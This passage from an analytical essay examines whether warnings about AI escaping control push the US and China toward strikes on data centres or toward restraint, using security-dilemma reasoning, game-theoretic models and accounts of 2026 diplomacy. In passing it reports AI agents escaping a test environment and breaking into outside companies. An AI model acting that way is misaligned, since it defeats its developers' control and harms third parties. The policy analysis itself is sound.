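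The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can justify force in self-defence, a lower bar than the International Court of Justice has set. An operation below the Court's threshold could therefore still provoke a military response. If a Chinese operation burned out an American data centre, Beijing might see it as sabotage while Washington believed it had a legal right to bomb in response.

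### What carries over to AI

Of the earlier justifications, the claim that the window for action is closing applies best to AI and is the most dangerous. A government that feared a runaway AI would easily find a deadline to name, and intelligence services could dispute it for years without settling it.

The nuclear cases are also misleading as precedents for AI, because they involved agreed rules and inspections. Iraq and Iran had signed a treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors could count kilograms of uranium. On 12 June 2025, a day before Israel attacked, the IAEA formally found Iran in breach of its obligations. Such findings can help an attacker as well as a negotiator, but they give everyone else some basis for judging whether the danger is real. No comparable body inspects AI projects for all governments, and the Security Council would have no agreed way to measure how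 close a system was to escaping.

Critics called the attackers in these cases hypocrites, because the United States had nuclear weapons and Israel almost certainly did too. Both could reply that they had kept control of their arsenals for decades. No country can yet say that about superintelligence, so a country that attacked AI development would find the same charge much harder to answer.

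## How a rival reacts to being described as the danger

A target government might accuse the people warning about its AI of hypocrisy, among other things. It would also have to decide whether they really feared an accident or wanted an excuse to hold the country back. If it suspected an excuse, it might protect its AI projects in ways that made an accident more likely.

### China's response to the CNAS report

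The nearest thing to a test came in September 2026, after the CNAS report raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres. Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that such ideas might become official policy, pointing out that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had helped found CNAS. It also took Stokes's remark about working backwards from the science as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start.

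The article mainly argued that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from a contest over rules to "fantasies of force". It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat. It promised that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed but did not say how, and it called for open international cooperation on AI.

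The newspaper's response never mentions loss of control, and Stokes's case for studying intervention hardly depends on that risk either. This limits what the episode can show, since the newspaper was responding to a proposal for preserving American primacy. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond if the American government said it feared an accident.

Other Chinese-language outlets were also hostile. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), published on a Chinese-Canadian news site, accepted that a think-tank report is not a government decision but argued that discussing strikes so openly would still poison the atmosphere. Its opening matches that of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the mainland news site 观察者网 (Guancha). 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributed the proposal to American anxiety, carried comments from Peng Jiahao, a Shanghai AI researcher. Since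 outlets copy from each other, the number of articles is poor evidence of how many people independently reached the same view.

No Chinese ministry appears to have commented publicly on the report. Officials may have thought it unimportant, or they may have wanted to avoid a quarrel three weeks before Xi Jinping met Trump. Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, and often uses harsher language than Chinese diplomats do. Its article shows an interpretation that the authorities were content to have foreigners read, but it can't show what Xi's advisers concluded in private or whether the armed forces changed any plans.

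### Why Beijing might suspect a pretext

Chinese officials did respond to other American claims about AI that month. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry replied that American companies used the same technique, and warned of firm countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies. A few days later, the Foreign Ministry criticized "fearmongering" when a reporter asked about Amodei's essay, which had called for a slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China.

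If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips, asked Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

According to the technology analyst Paul Triolo, Beijing has already seen a safety argument turn into a policy against China. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces American chip controls partly to researchers who wanted to limit access to computing power to prevent misuse of advanced AI. He writes that the focus narrowed from misuse in general to China around 2021 and 2022, and the first sweeping controls followed in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, among the people whose work led to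 the controls. Triolo is a strong critic of the policy, and officials also had military reasons for it. Still, this history could lead a Chinese official to expect that the next safety argument will also become a policy against China.

A rival can't tell from a warning alone whether the government giving it fears an accident or wants to keep its lead. A government that feared an accident should also be willing to slow its own comparable projects. American officials have mostly argued for the opposite. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, said the military had to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite share its users' aims. If the United States then said it wanted to bomb a Chinese laboratory because of imperfect alignment, Chinese officials would struggle to believe that was the reason.

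Suspicion also suits Beijing, since it lets officials dismiss a warning without answering it. But they do not deny that people could lose control of AI. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that listed AI that copies itself, acquires resources and tries to take control from people among future risks. More recently, the Defence Ministry used the same warning to criticize the United States. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that giving algorithms power over life and death risked "technological runaway", and that the dystopia of *The Terminator* might come true. He insisted that people must keep control of all AI weapons.

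The American and Chinese governments can each accept that AI might escape control while believing that the other is more likely to let it happen. American officials who hope to persuade Beijing would need to convince it that a Chinese laboratory could be the source and that Washington can judge that risk fairly, but they may not need to convince it that the danger exists.

### How the security dilemma works

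International relations scholars use the term security dilemma for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so that the other responds and both end up worse off. Neither has to want a war. In the case of AI and loss of control, it could develop as follows:

1. American officials say that a Chinese project may escape control and that they might have to stop it.
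2. Chinese officials can't tell whether the United States would attack only a runaway system or any system that threatened its lead, so they prepare for the worse possibility.
3. They move the project somewhere safer, tell its engineers to stop publishing and hurry to finish.
4. American intelligence agencies now see less of the project, and what they do see looks like a secret crash programme.
5. Their estimates of the danger rise, and Washington prepares more seriously for an attack, which seems to confirm what Chinese officials suspected at step 2.

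Fear of a rival's AI project can partly come true, because a project that becomes secret and hurried in response to being described as the danger may be more likely to escape control. In the usual security dilemma, a state might mistake its neighbour's defensive weapons for offensive ones, but its mistake doesn't make those weapons offensive.

Step 2 depends on how hard it is to tell one kind of AI from another. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) explains the rivalry by "dual-use distinguishability", the ease with which a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. AI's distinguishability is low because the same data centre could serve hospitals or train a weapon. It is just as hard to tell a careful project from a reckless one.

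Step 2 also requires Chinese officials to think an attack is possible, and they were accusing the United States of preparing sabotage before anyone at CNAS wrote about it. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that on 27 August, the day CNAS published its report, a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of planting the means for future destructive cyberattacks in Chinese infrastructure, including the centre that keeps the country's official time.

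The United States and China may already have gone through one round of the dilemma. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the American chatbot's success made Chinese officials afraid of falling behind and of what it might do to the Party's ideology and hold on power. They regulated generative AI at home while promoting Chinese models. When DeepSeek's model proved impressive, Americans became anxious in turn. Fear of competition and of political unrest was enough to drive this sequence, so a warning about runaway AI would add to a rivalry that can already sustain itself.

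A threat from abroad may also help Beijing at home. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government acts as the securitizing actor, presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize an audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng attributes this to old anxieties about technological backwardness, the needs of the regime and competition with other great powers. He thinks securitization works well on the domestic audience but could make Chinese AI policy inward-looking and nationalistic, which would harm the industry the policy is meant to help. If he is right, an American proposal to bomb data centres gives officials in Beijing an argument for demanding obedience from companies that would rather sell abroad.

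Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that outside pressure has already had this effect. China aimed to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025 but had reached only about 30% by 2024, partly because local governments put growth ahead of national strategy. According to Bartley, American export bans then led planners in Beijing to take tighter control of chips and computing. The timing only partly supports him. The self-sufficiency target is about a decade old, and the two planning documents he cites as signs of tighter coordination date from July 2021 and August 2022, after earlier American restrictions but before the October 2022 controls. The bans probably strengthened a policy that Beijing already wanted. They also cost Chinese companies money, and a think-tank report may have much less effect.

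### What a threatened government might do to its own projects

No public evidence shows that China has moved, hidden or accelerated an AI project because of the CNAS report. But a government that took such threats seriously would have several ways to protect its projects, and most of them could make the projects harder to control.

A rival described as the danger could impose secrecy on its AI engineers. They would stop publishing their methods and test results, so fewer outsiders could spot a dangerous flaw. Some of this has begun for other reasons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States over security concerns, which also keeps them away from foreign safety researchers. Triolo sees a similar trend in the United States, where he expects companies and the government to keep the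 most capable systems to themselves, leaving even allies unsure how close anyone is to AGI. But Xi still promotes China as a pioneer of open-source AI, so threats have not yet pushed Chinese companies into general secrecy.

Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersal as one way to make an attack less tempting. But a project spread over twenty sites needs more copies of its models and more people with access to them. If the AI began to act on its own, its developers would have to find and shut down every copy, perhaps while some sites were out of contact.

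Hardened sites have mixed effects. A buried data centre with its own power supply can survive bombing, but the authorities would also find it harder to cut off in an emergency, and foreign inspectors might never get in. However, if the site has no internet connection, it could contain an AI much more securely than the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped, and its guards would make the model harder to steal. Hardening could therefore reduce the risk of an escape if the government isolates the AI as well as protecting the building.

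The most worrying response is to go faster, since a government that expects an attack has a reason to finish before it comes. Suppose six months of safety tests would cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 10%, and the government values a controlled superintelligence at 100 and an uncontrolled one at −100. Without any threat of attack, testing is better, with an expected value of 80 compared with 60 for skipping the tests. Now add a 5% chance each month that a rival destroys the unfinished project, leaving the government with nothing. The project then has a 74% chance of surviving the six months, so the expected value of testing falls to about 59, and skipping the tests becomes slightly better.

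These numbers are invented. They assume that no rival would attack a finished system, and they depend on how bad the leader thinks an escape would be. If the leader values an uncontrolled superintelligence at −200, testing is better even under threat, by about 51 to 40. A leader who believed the warning might keep testing, while one who thought it a pretext would be more tempted to stop testing. The threat is therefore most likely to backfire when the government it targets does not believe the reason given for it.

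Fear of a rival can lower safety standards even without a threat of attack. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that people in the AI industry use the supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk from military AI than engineers would accept from other critical systems. They compare this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr thought that experts should measure risks and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. His example shows that a country can keep safety limits despite a rivalry. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that talk of "existential" risk distracts from ordinary engineering standards, so they would probably regard the warning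 about loss of control as part of the problem.

Finally, the government could threaten to retaliate for sabotage. This might deter an attack, but it would make accidents more dangerous. Officials told to expect sabotage might blame the enemy when their own AI misbehaved. They could then restore the system from a copy with the same defect, or retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

### Whether publishing an incident gives a rival ammunition

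In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR published accounts of how AI agents had broken into outside companies. Such reports help other developers fix their tests, but they also show foreign governments that a particular company has lost control of its agents at least once. A Chinese company's own account of an escape could be ideal evidence for American agencies looking for grounds to intervene in China, and the company could hardly deny it.

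The American disclosures do not seem to have had this effect on China. The best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, published on 13 September. WYSO reports that he cited the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, and also feared for the country's "political, institutional, and ideological security". In this account, he was worried about what hostile people could do with American AI. He did not argue that the Americans could not control it or that China should attack their laboratories.

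The incidents may have made American AI look more powerful to him but no less controlled, although the companies had already been advertising their models' hacking skills. The two governments later agreed to a channel for reporting incidents, which suggests that disclosure did not make cooperation impossible.

This was an easy test, however, because the companies that published these accounts were American and nobody in China was publicly proposing military strikes on California. A Chinese company considering whether to report a similar escape would know about the CNAS report. It would probably ask the government first, and the government would have good reason to refuse.

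A rival that reasoned carefully would see that disclosing an incident can be evidence of good management. Suppose, again with invented figures, that careful and careless projects are equally common. Careful ones have a 30% chance of an incident and report two-thirds of their incidents, while careless ones have a 60% chance and report a tenth. Then 20% of careful projects publish a report, against 6% of careless ones. The probability that a project is careful is about 77% if it has published a report and about 46% if it has stayed silent. Disclosure would still not protect a company from a government that had already decided to attack and was looking for a justification.

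### Whether talk of a race is itself dangerous

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of describing AI development as a race from those of actually racing. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict would grow, and they looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration. They accepted that there was real rivalry, since research groups were already competing for scarce talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. CNAS itself published a similar warning in *Killer Apps* (2019), which argued that the "arms race" narrative rested on a mistaken view of AI's risks and was creating new ones.

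Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. In another passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he calls the story of a US-China race for dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West, often by people who benefit from it. He argues that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. CNAS partly agrees, although it finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

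The effect is easiest to see in arguments over regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies use national security to argue against rules at home and to reduce international initiatives to statements of principle. Its examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. This is good evidence that politicians find talk of an AI race useful, but weaker evidence that they would have regulated AI without it, since Cruz might have opposed the rules anyway.

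The main objection is that the rivalry came first and talk of danger only describes it. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The American chip controls of October 2022 came a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer dates the Biden administration's growing concern with AGI to after ChatGPT's release. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes an account of private conversations in which Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China. On this view, two great powers that distrust each other would compete over any technology this important, however people described it.

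The objection shows that rhetoric did not create the rivalry, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does not depend on rhetoric having created it. Countries can compete to sell AI or to use it in factories without racing to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Talk of a race could turn the first kind of competition into the second. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, since Beijing might be taking AGI more seriously simply because the technology has improved.

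Anyone who warns that China is about to lose control of a superintelligence assumes that China is close to building one. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's priorities, that assumption is currently false, and an American government that acted on it might give Beijing its best reason yet to start building one.

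## When the same warning supports restraint, and how its wording matters

Chinese officials could also draw a different lesson from the warning. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, building one would endanger China too, so Beijing would have its own reason to hold back, as would Washington. A warning that makes some leaders want to attack could therefore make others want to slow down together, and several researchers have tried to work out when that would happen.

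### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

People who want the United States to build superintelligence before China usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption, along with the assumption that governments are rational and well informed, and ask what else follows from it:

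1. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, if that country lost control.
2. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very quickly, because rivals could otherwise keep up. In theory, very quick improvement is also when people are most likely to lose control.
3. A race leaves less time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

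They argue that nobody can consistently believe both that a superintelligence would overpower China and that it would be harmless to Americans if it escaped. They do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

Katzke and Futerman add two other dangers. Rivals might go to war to stop the project, and whoever controlled a superintelligence would have so much power at home that American democracy would probably not survive. They conclude that informed governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma.

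In the game called a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, uses nuclear weapons to explain how this game differs from a prisoner's dilemma. If building a bomb costs 1 and lets a country take 2 from an unarmed rival, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each should build one whatever the other does. Using the bomb against a nuclear-armed enemy is a stag hunt, since each side would rather hold its fire as long as the other does. The risk of losing control makes building a superintelligence more like using a bomb than building one, because the finished system could destroy its owner.

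A leader could accept all this and still trust their own engineers to keep control. The danger to democracy might not deter someone who expected to hold the power. Katzke and Futerman's argument also helps explain why states might attack. They write that China or Russia might rationally consider a limited strike on American data centres or chip factories to remove the American lead. Leaders who understood the argument would have good reason to negotiate, but if negotiations failed, they might also see a reason to strike first.

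### The conditions for stable cooperation

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, put the choice into a simple model. Two countries each choose a steady pace of development or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. One of them is certain to build AGI. The letters here are separate from those in the earlier model of attack:

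- **A** is what the first country to build AGI gains, and **B** is the smaller gain to the other country;
- **x** is the chance that a steady country still comes first against one that accelerates, which is less than half;
- **c** is the loss that both countries suffer if either one accelerates, whether from uncontrolled AI, misuse or war.

If one country stays steady, the other can improve its expected share of the prize by accelerating. Call this improvement g:

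g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If c is greater than g, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither country gains by breaking it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because once one country accelerates, both will suffer the loss c anyway, and the other only makes itself more likely to come second by holding back.

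Abraham and colleagues' algebra can be extended to a leader who thinks there is a chance q that the rival will stay steady. Given the payoffs, the leader should stay steady too if q is greater than g divided by c. The table illustrates this with invented values. The first three rows set A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, and the last raises A to 260.

| Leader's beliefs | g | c | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed |
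|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear of a shared disaster | 20 | 10 | No amount is enough |
| Moderate fear | 20 | 25 | 80% |
| Strong fear | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Strong fear, but a larger prize | 60 | 40 | No amount is enough |

A warning about loss of control raises c, so leaders need less trust in each other to cooperate. But if it also persuades them that AGI would be a much larger prize, they may end up back in a prisoner's dilemma.

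The model assumes that the shared loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a leader who expects the rival to race gains no safety by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would change the result. If a country's own acceleration adds a separate danger greater than g, the country should stay steady even if it is sure that its rival will race. As with the halt, leaders have most reason to hold back when they fear that their own project might escape.

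Abraham and colleagues also let the countries earn money from AI over many rounds until one of them builds AGI. Let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and m the extra amount a country earns per round by staying steady when the other does. If both keep to the pace they choose at the start, restraint is stable when

m > (g − c)(1 − p)/p.

In the first row of the table, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a steady pace has to yield only about 1.1 more per round for restraint to become stable, compared with 10 more if the chance is 50%. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier while AGI is distant.

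That conclusion assumes that careful development is more profitable in the meantime, which AI companies do not seem to believe. If accelerating instead earns 2 more per round, restraint is never stable with the values in the first row. With those in the second row, it is stable if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round but not if the chance is 10%. Leaders who fear a disaster more than they want the prize may therefore find restraint easier as AGI approaches, because they have less revenue to give up before the danger arrives.

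The countries could also agree to stay steady unless either cheats, in which case both would accelerate permanently. This agreement can hold if AGI is distant enough and both countries gain more from joint restraint than from a joint race. It fails if they cannot detect cheating.

Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that a shared danger can help cooperation, but he is less optimistic about repetition. In his first model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but both settle on sabotage. He then adds possible AGI "wonder weapons", repeated decisions and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the relationship less stable. Only his last addition, the shared risks described earlier, could create conditions for cooperation.

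So far, the United States and China have raced. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that both are investing faster while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe, even though investors usually wait when the future is extremely uncertain. Tan models this as a race in which each side moves early because the other might. In the RAND model, leaders also race when they have little confidence in their rival. Fear of a disaster does not stop them, because they expect to suffer it whether or not they race.

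### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same benefits and dangers. It is hard to tell whether the American and Chinese governments do, but they have begun to talk about AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the talks as part of a wider, fragile improvement in relations, with meetings between the two presidents in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026.

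The American and Chinese presidents called for a channel for further talks at their May meeting, and officials from the two countries held the first formal dialogue on AI in September. The dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

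Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November. The White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't necessarily mean that the talks will focus on superintelligence in the narrower sense.

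The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Each would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

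The channel still lacks some basic details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious by most standards, but one American company had attacked another, and Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing.

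In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the wording of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Centrum.cz's Czech-language report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific military limits either. It adds that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points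 out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (udn) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a follow-up session for 27 November. Gilad Abiri (2026) was looking forward to it three days beforehand in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin. By early December, neither government seemed to have said publicly whether the session had taken place or what it had achieved.

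This diplomacy addresses loss of control only in general terms. Xi's reference to human control comes closest to naming it. Neither president is reported to have said that AI might escape its developers and threaten everyone's survival, and Bessent's "shared risks" could include terrorism or more ordinary accidents. The military understanding deals mainly with officers who let a machine decide, so an AI could still escape from a laboratory even if the government there followed that rule perfectly.

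The talks are weak evidence that fear of losing control produces restraint. Neither government has agreed to slow anything down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Bessent calling Chinese models "dangerous" and arguing that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump announced "joint guardrails", then repeated that whoever wins the race wins. The presidents had also discussed AI in May, before the summer's break-ins, so the break-ins cannot explain why the talks began. A wish to preserve the trade truce may be a better explanation. Still, the talks show that two governments in a race can discuss the dangers without either first giving up its lead.

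### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, proposes an alternative to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance:** the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would coordinate on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists designing biological weapons.
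- **Intelligence:** Washington would learn as much as it could about AI programmes abroad, and would watch for signs of misuse and loss of control.
- **Investment:** the United States would keep developing AI so that it did not fall far enough behind to panic.
- **Resilience:** it would protect its AI industry against attack and prepare the rest of society for harm from AI, with better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and research on controlling AI.

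Mazarr thinks MAIM copies the wrong part of the Cold War. In his view, peace between the nuclear powers depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a standing threat to attack first. He also doubts that MAIM's threat is credible. Each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, too many for the other to destroy without nuclear weapons, and a state that completed its superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. He and two colleagues had earlier warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

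His proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If it comes in many small steps, no government will face a single moment when it must attack or lose forever. He expects loss of control to appear gradually too, as a series of separate incidents, some severe, and argues that two countries bombing each other's data centres would not solve that problem.

A promise not to attack would be easy to keep if AI progressed gradually, but hardest to keep, and most valuable, if an AI began to improve itself quickly. Mazarr says the strategy has "shock absorbers" for such moments. The strategy's four parts also conflict in places. A government that hides and disperses its AI infrastructure cannot easily be transparent about it, and continued investment keeps both countries moving towards the technology they fear. Like the RAND proposal by Frelinger and Mueller for riding out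 the arrival of AGI, the plan seems better designed to prevent a war over AI than to prevent an AI escape. That may be the right priority for a leader who thinks an escape is unlikely.

Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so they would need some way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful about this. They argue that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy, and that inspection has historically worked under those conditions. The claim that it would look different conflicts with Kot's view that AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The claim about economic separation fits a secret government project better than the AI industry of 2026, in which companies sell the models they hope will help them build superintelligence.

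Imperfect inspection can still be useful. Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance that the rival is keeping to an agreed pace. Inspectors catch 80% of cheats and wrongly accuse 10% of honest governments. If they report no cheating, the leader's confidence should rise from 50% to about 82%, just enough to satisfy the leader with moderate fear in the earlier table. If the inspectors caught only 30% of cheats, a clean report would raise confidence to just 56%, which would satisfy only the leader with strong fear. So the more strongly both governments believe the warning, the less accurate inspection needs to be, though belief can only partly make up for poor inspection.

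The incident channel does not provide this kind of check, because each government decides what to report. It could still help build confidence if one side reported something embarrassing before the other found out.

### Whether to warn at all

In these models, leaders must understand how dangerous AI might become in order to cooperate, but Clark observed that teaching them how powerful it might become could also tempt them to attack. He thinks people who advise governments must therefore choose between informing policymakers thoroughly and mostly avoiding the subject in the hope that powerful machines bring stability when they arrive. He writes that most people would immediately say leaders should know, but he does not think this settles the matter.

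The case for staying silent about loss-of-control risk is that a government will not bomb a data centre it considers unimportant. This is a serious argument if the speaker thinks escape is unlikely and war is the larger danger. It has some support from Mazarr, who reports that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seems to expect a sudden and decisive defeat in AI, and thinks this keeps them calm.

However, even if nobody warned about loss of control, leaders would still hear about AI's power from the companies selling it, their own generals and each other. Without the warnings, they would learn what they could gain from AI but not how dangerous it is. In the RAND model, g would then rise while c stayed low, which creates a prisoner's dilemma.

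Silence would also do nothing to reduce the danger. Officials who had never heard of it would not ask for tests, pay for research on control or negotiate with Beijing. They would probably learn of it during an emergency, when there was least time for talks. Advisers who kept quiet also could not count on everybody else doing the same, because the public is already uneasy. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

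Clark's dilemma is therefore a better argument for describing AI's power carefully than for staying silent about its dangers. A speaker who doubts that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage should say so as clearly as they describe the risk of escape. This doesn't help a speaker who believes the advantage would be decisive. That person has to choose between frightening leaders and misleading them, and can reduce the harm only through how they describe the danger and what response they ask for.

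### Ways of wording a warning

Scholars of climate policy have faced a similar choice. Olaf Corry's *Securitisation and 'Riskification'* (2012) distinguishes a threat, which a government can try to repel or destroy, from a risk, a set of conditions that make harm possible and call for long-term precautions, many of them at home. *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), by Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann, combines this distinction with one between dangers to the planet, to a territory and to individuals. In these terms, a warning about a Chinese AI project usually describes a threat to a territory, while a warning that any developer might lose control describes a risk to the planet.

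A speaker could also aim for desecuritization, treating AI as ordinary business for regulators and trade officials. Wæver generally preferred this to invoking security. The September dialogue moved partly in that direction, since finance and trade officials discussed AI during talks about tariffs. Abiri suggests that in the next round the governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would go further. Officials who meet regularly about testing standards are less likely to misread each other in a crisis. But if AI is one item in a trade negotiation, either government can withdraw cooperation on safety during a dispute about chips.

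To see what difference the wording makes, suppose an American official has an intelligence report that a Chinese laboratory may be unable to control its next model. The official might describe it as a threat:

> A Chinese laboratory is months away from a superintelligence that its own engineers cannot control. If it escapes, our country will not survive. We cannot wait for Beijing to act, and we must be ready to stop the project by any means we have.

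Or as a risk:

> An AI that can design its own successor may escape the control of any developer, American or Chinese. No developer has shown that it can prevent this. We should require outside tests before anyone trains such a system, starting with our own companies, and we will let Chinese inspectors check our results if China lets us check theirs.

| | Threat-based version | Risk-based version |
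|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | One Chinese laboratory | Any developer that trains such a system |
| Time to act | Months | No deadline, and the precautions continue |
| Measures a government could justify with it | Sabotage, air strikes, secrecy about the evidence | Tests, licences, inspections, incident reports |
| What it asks of the United States | Nothing at home | The same tests |
| How China could satisfy the speaker | Unclear | Accept tests and share the results |

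The last two rows are probably the most important for Beijing. If an official asks American companies to accept the same tests, the warning is harder to dismiss as a pretext, and China could respond without admitting that its laboratory was reckless. Naming a danger common to all projects would not be enough, because the earlier argument for bombing a data centre on humanity's behalf also relied on a common danger. This warning differs because it comes with an offer to test American projects first and to let the other side check.

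A drawback of the risk-based version is that it leaves out the intelligence about the Chinese laboratory. If the report is accurate, somebody needs to act on it. The official could send the evidence privately to Beijing through the incident channel, along with whatever is known about fixing the fault. That would avoid a public accusation, although it might reveal how the United States obtained the information.

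Risk-based language does not rule out force either. If China refused inspections, a later speaker could present the refusal as proof of guilt, as the American and British governments did with Iraq's record of obstructing inspectors. Such language could also justify permanent surveillance of everyone who owns enough chips, which is close to what Hobson and Corry fear. These are smaller dangers than a war between nuclear powers, but a sensible agreement would specify in advance what a failed or refused inspection permits.

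These claims rest mostly on reasoning about which actions each version of the warning would make acceptable. Nobody appears to have tested the versions on officials. A leader who already wanted to attack China would also not need an official's wording to do it.

### Whether mild language can move governments

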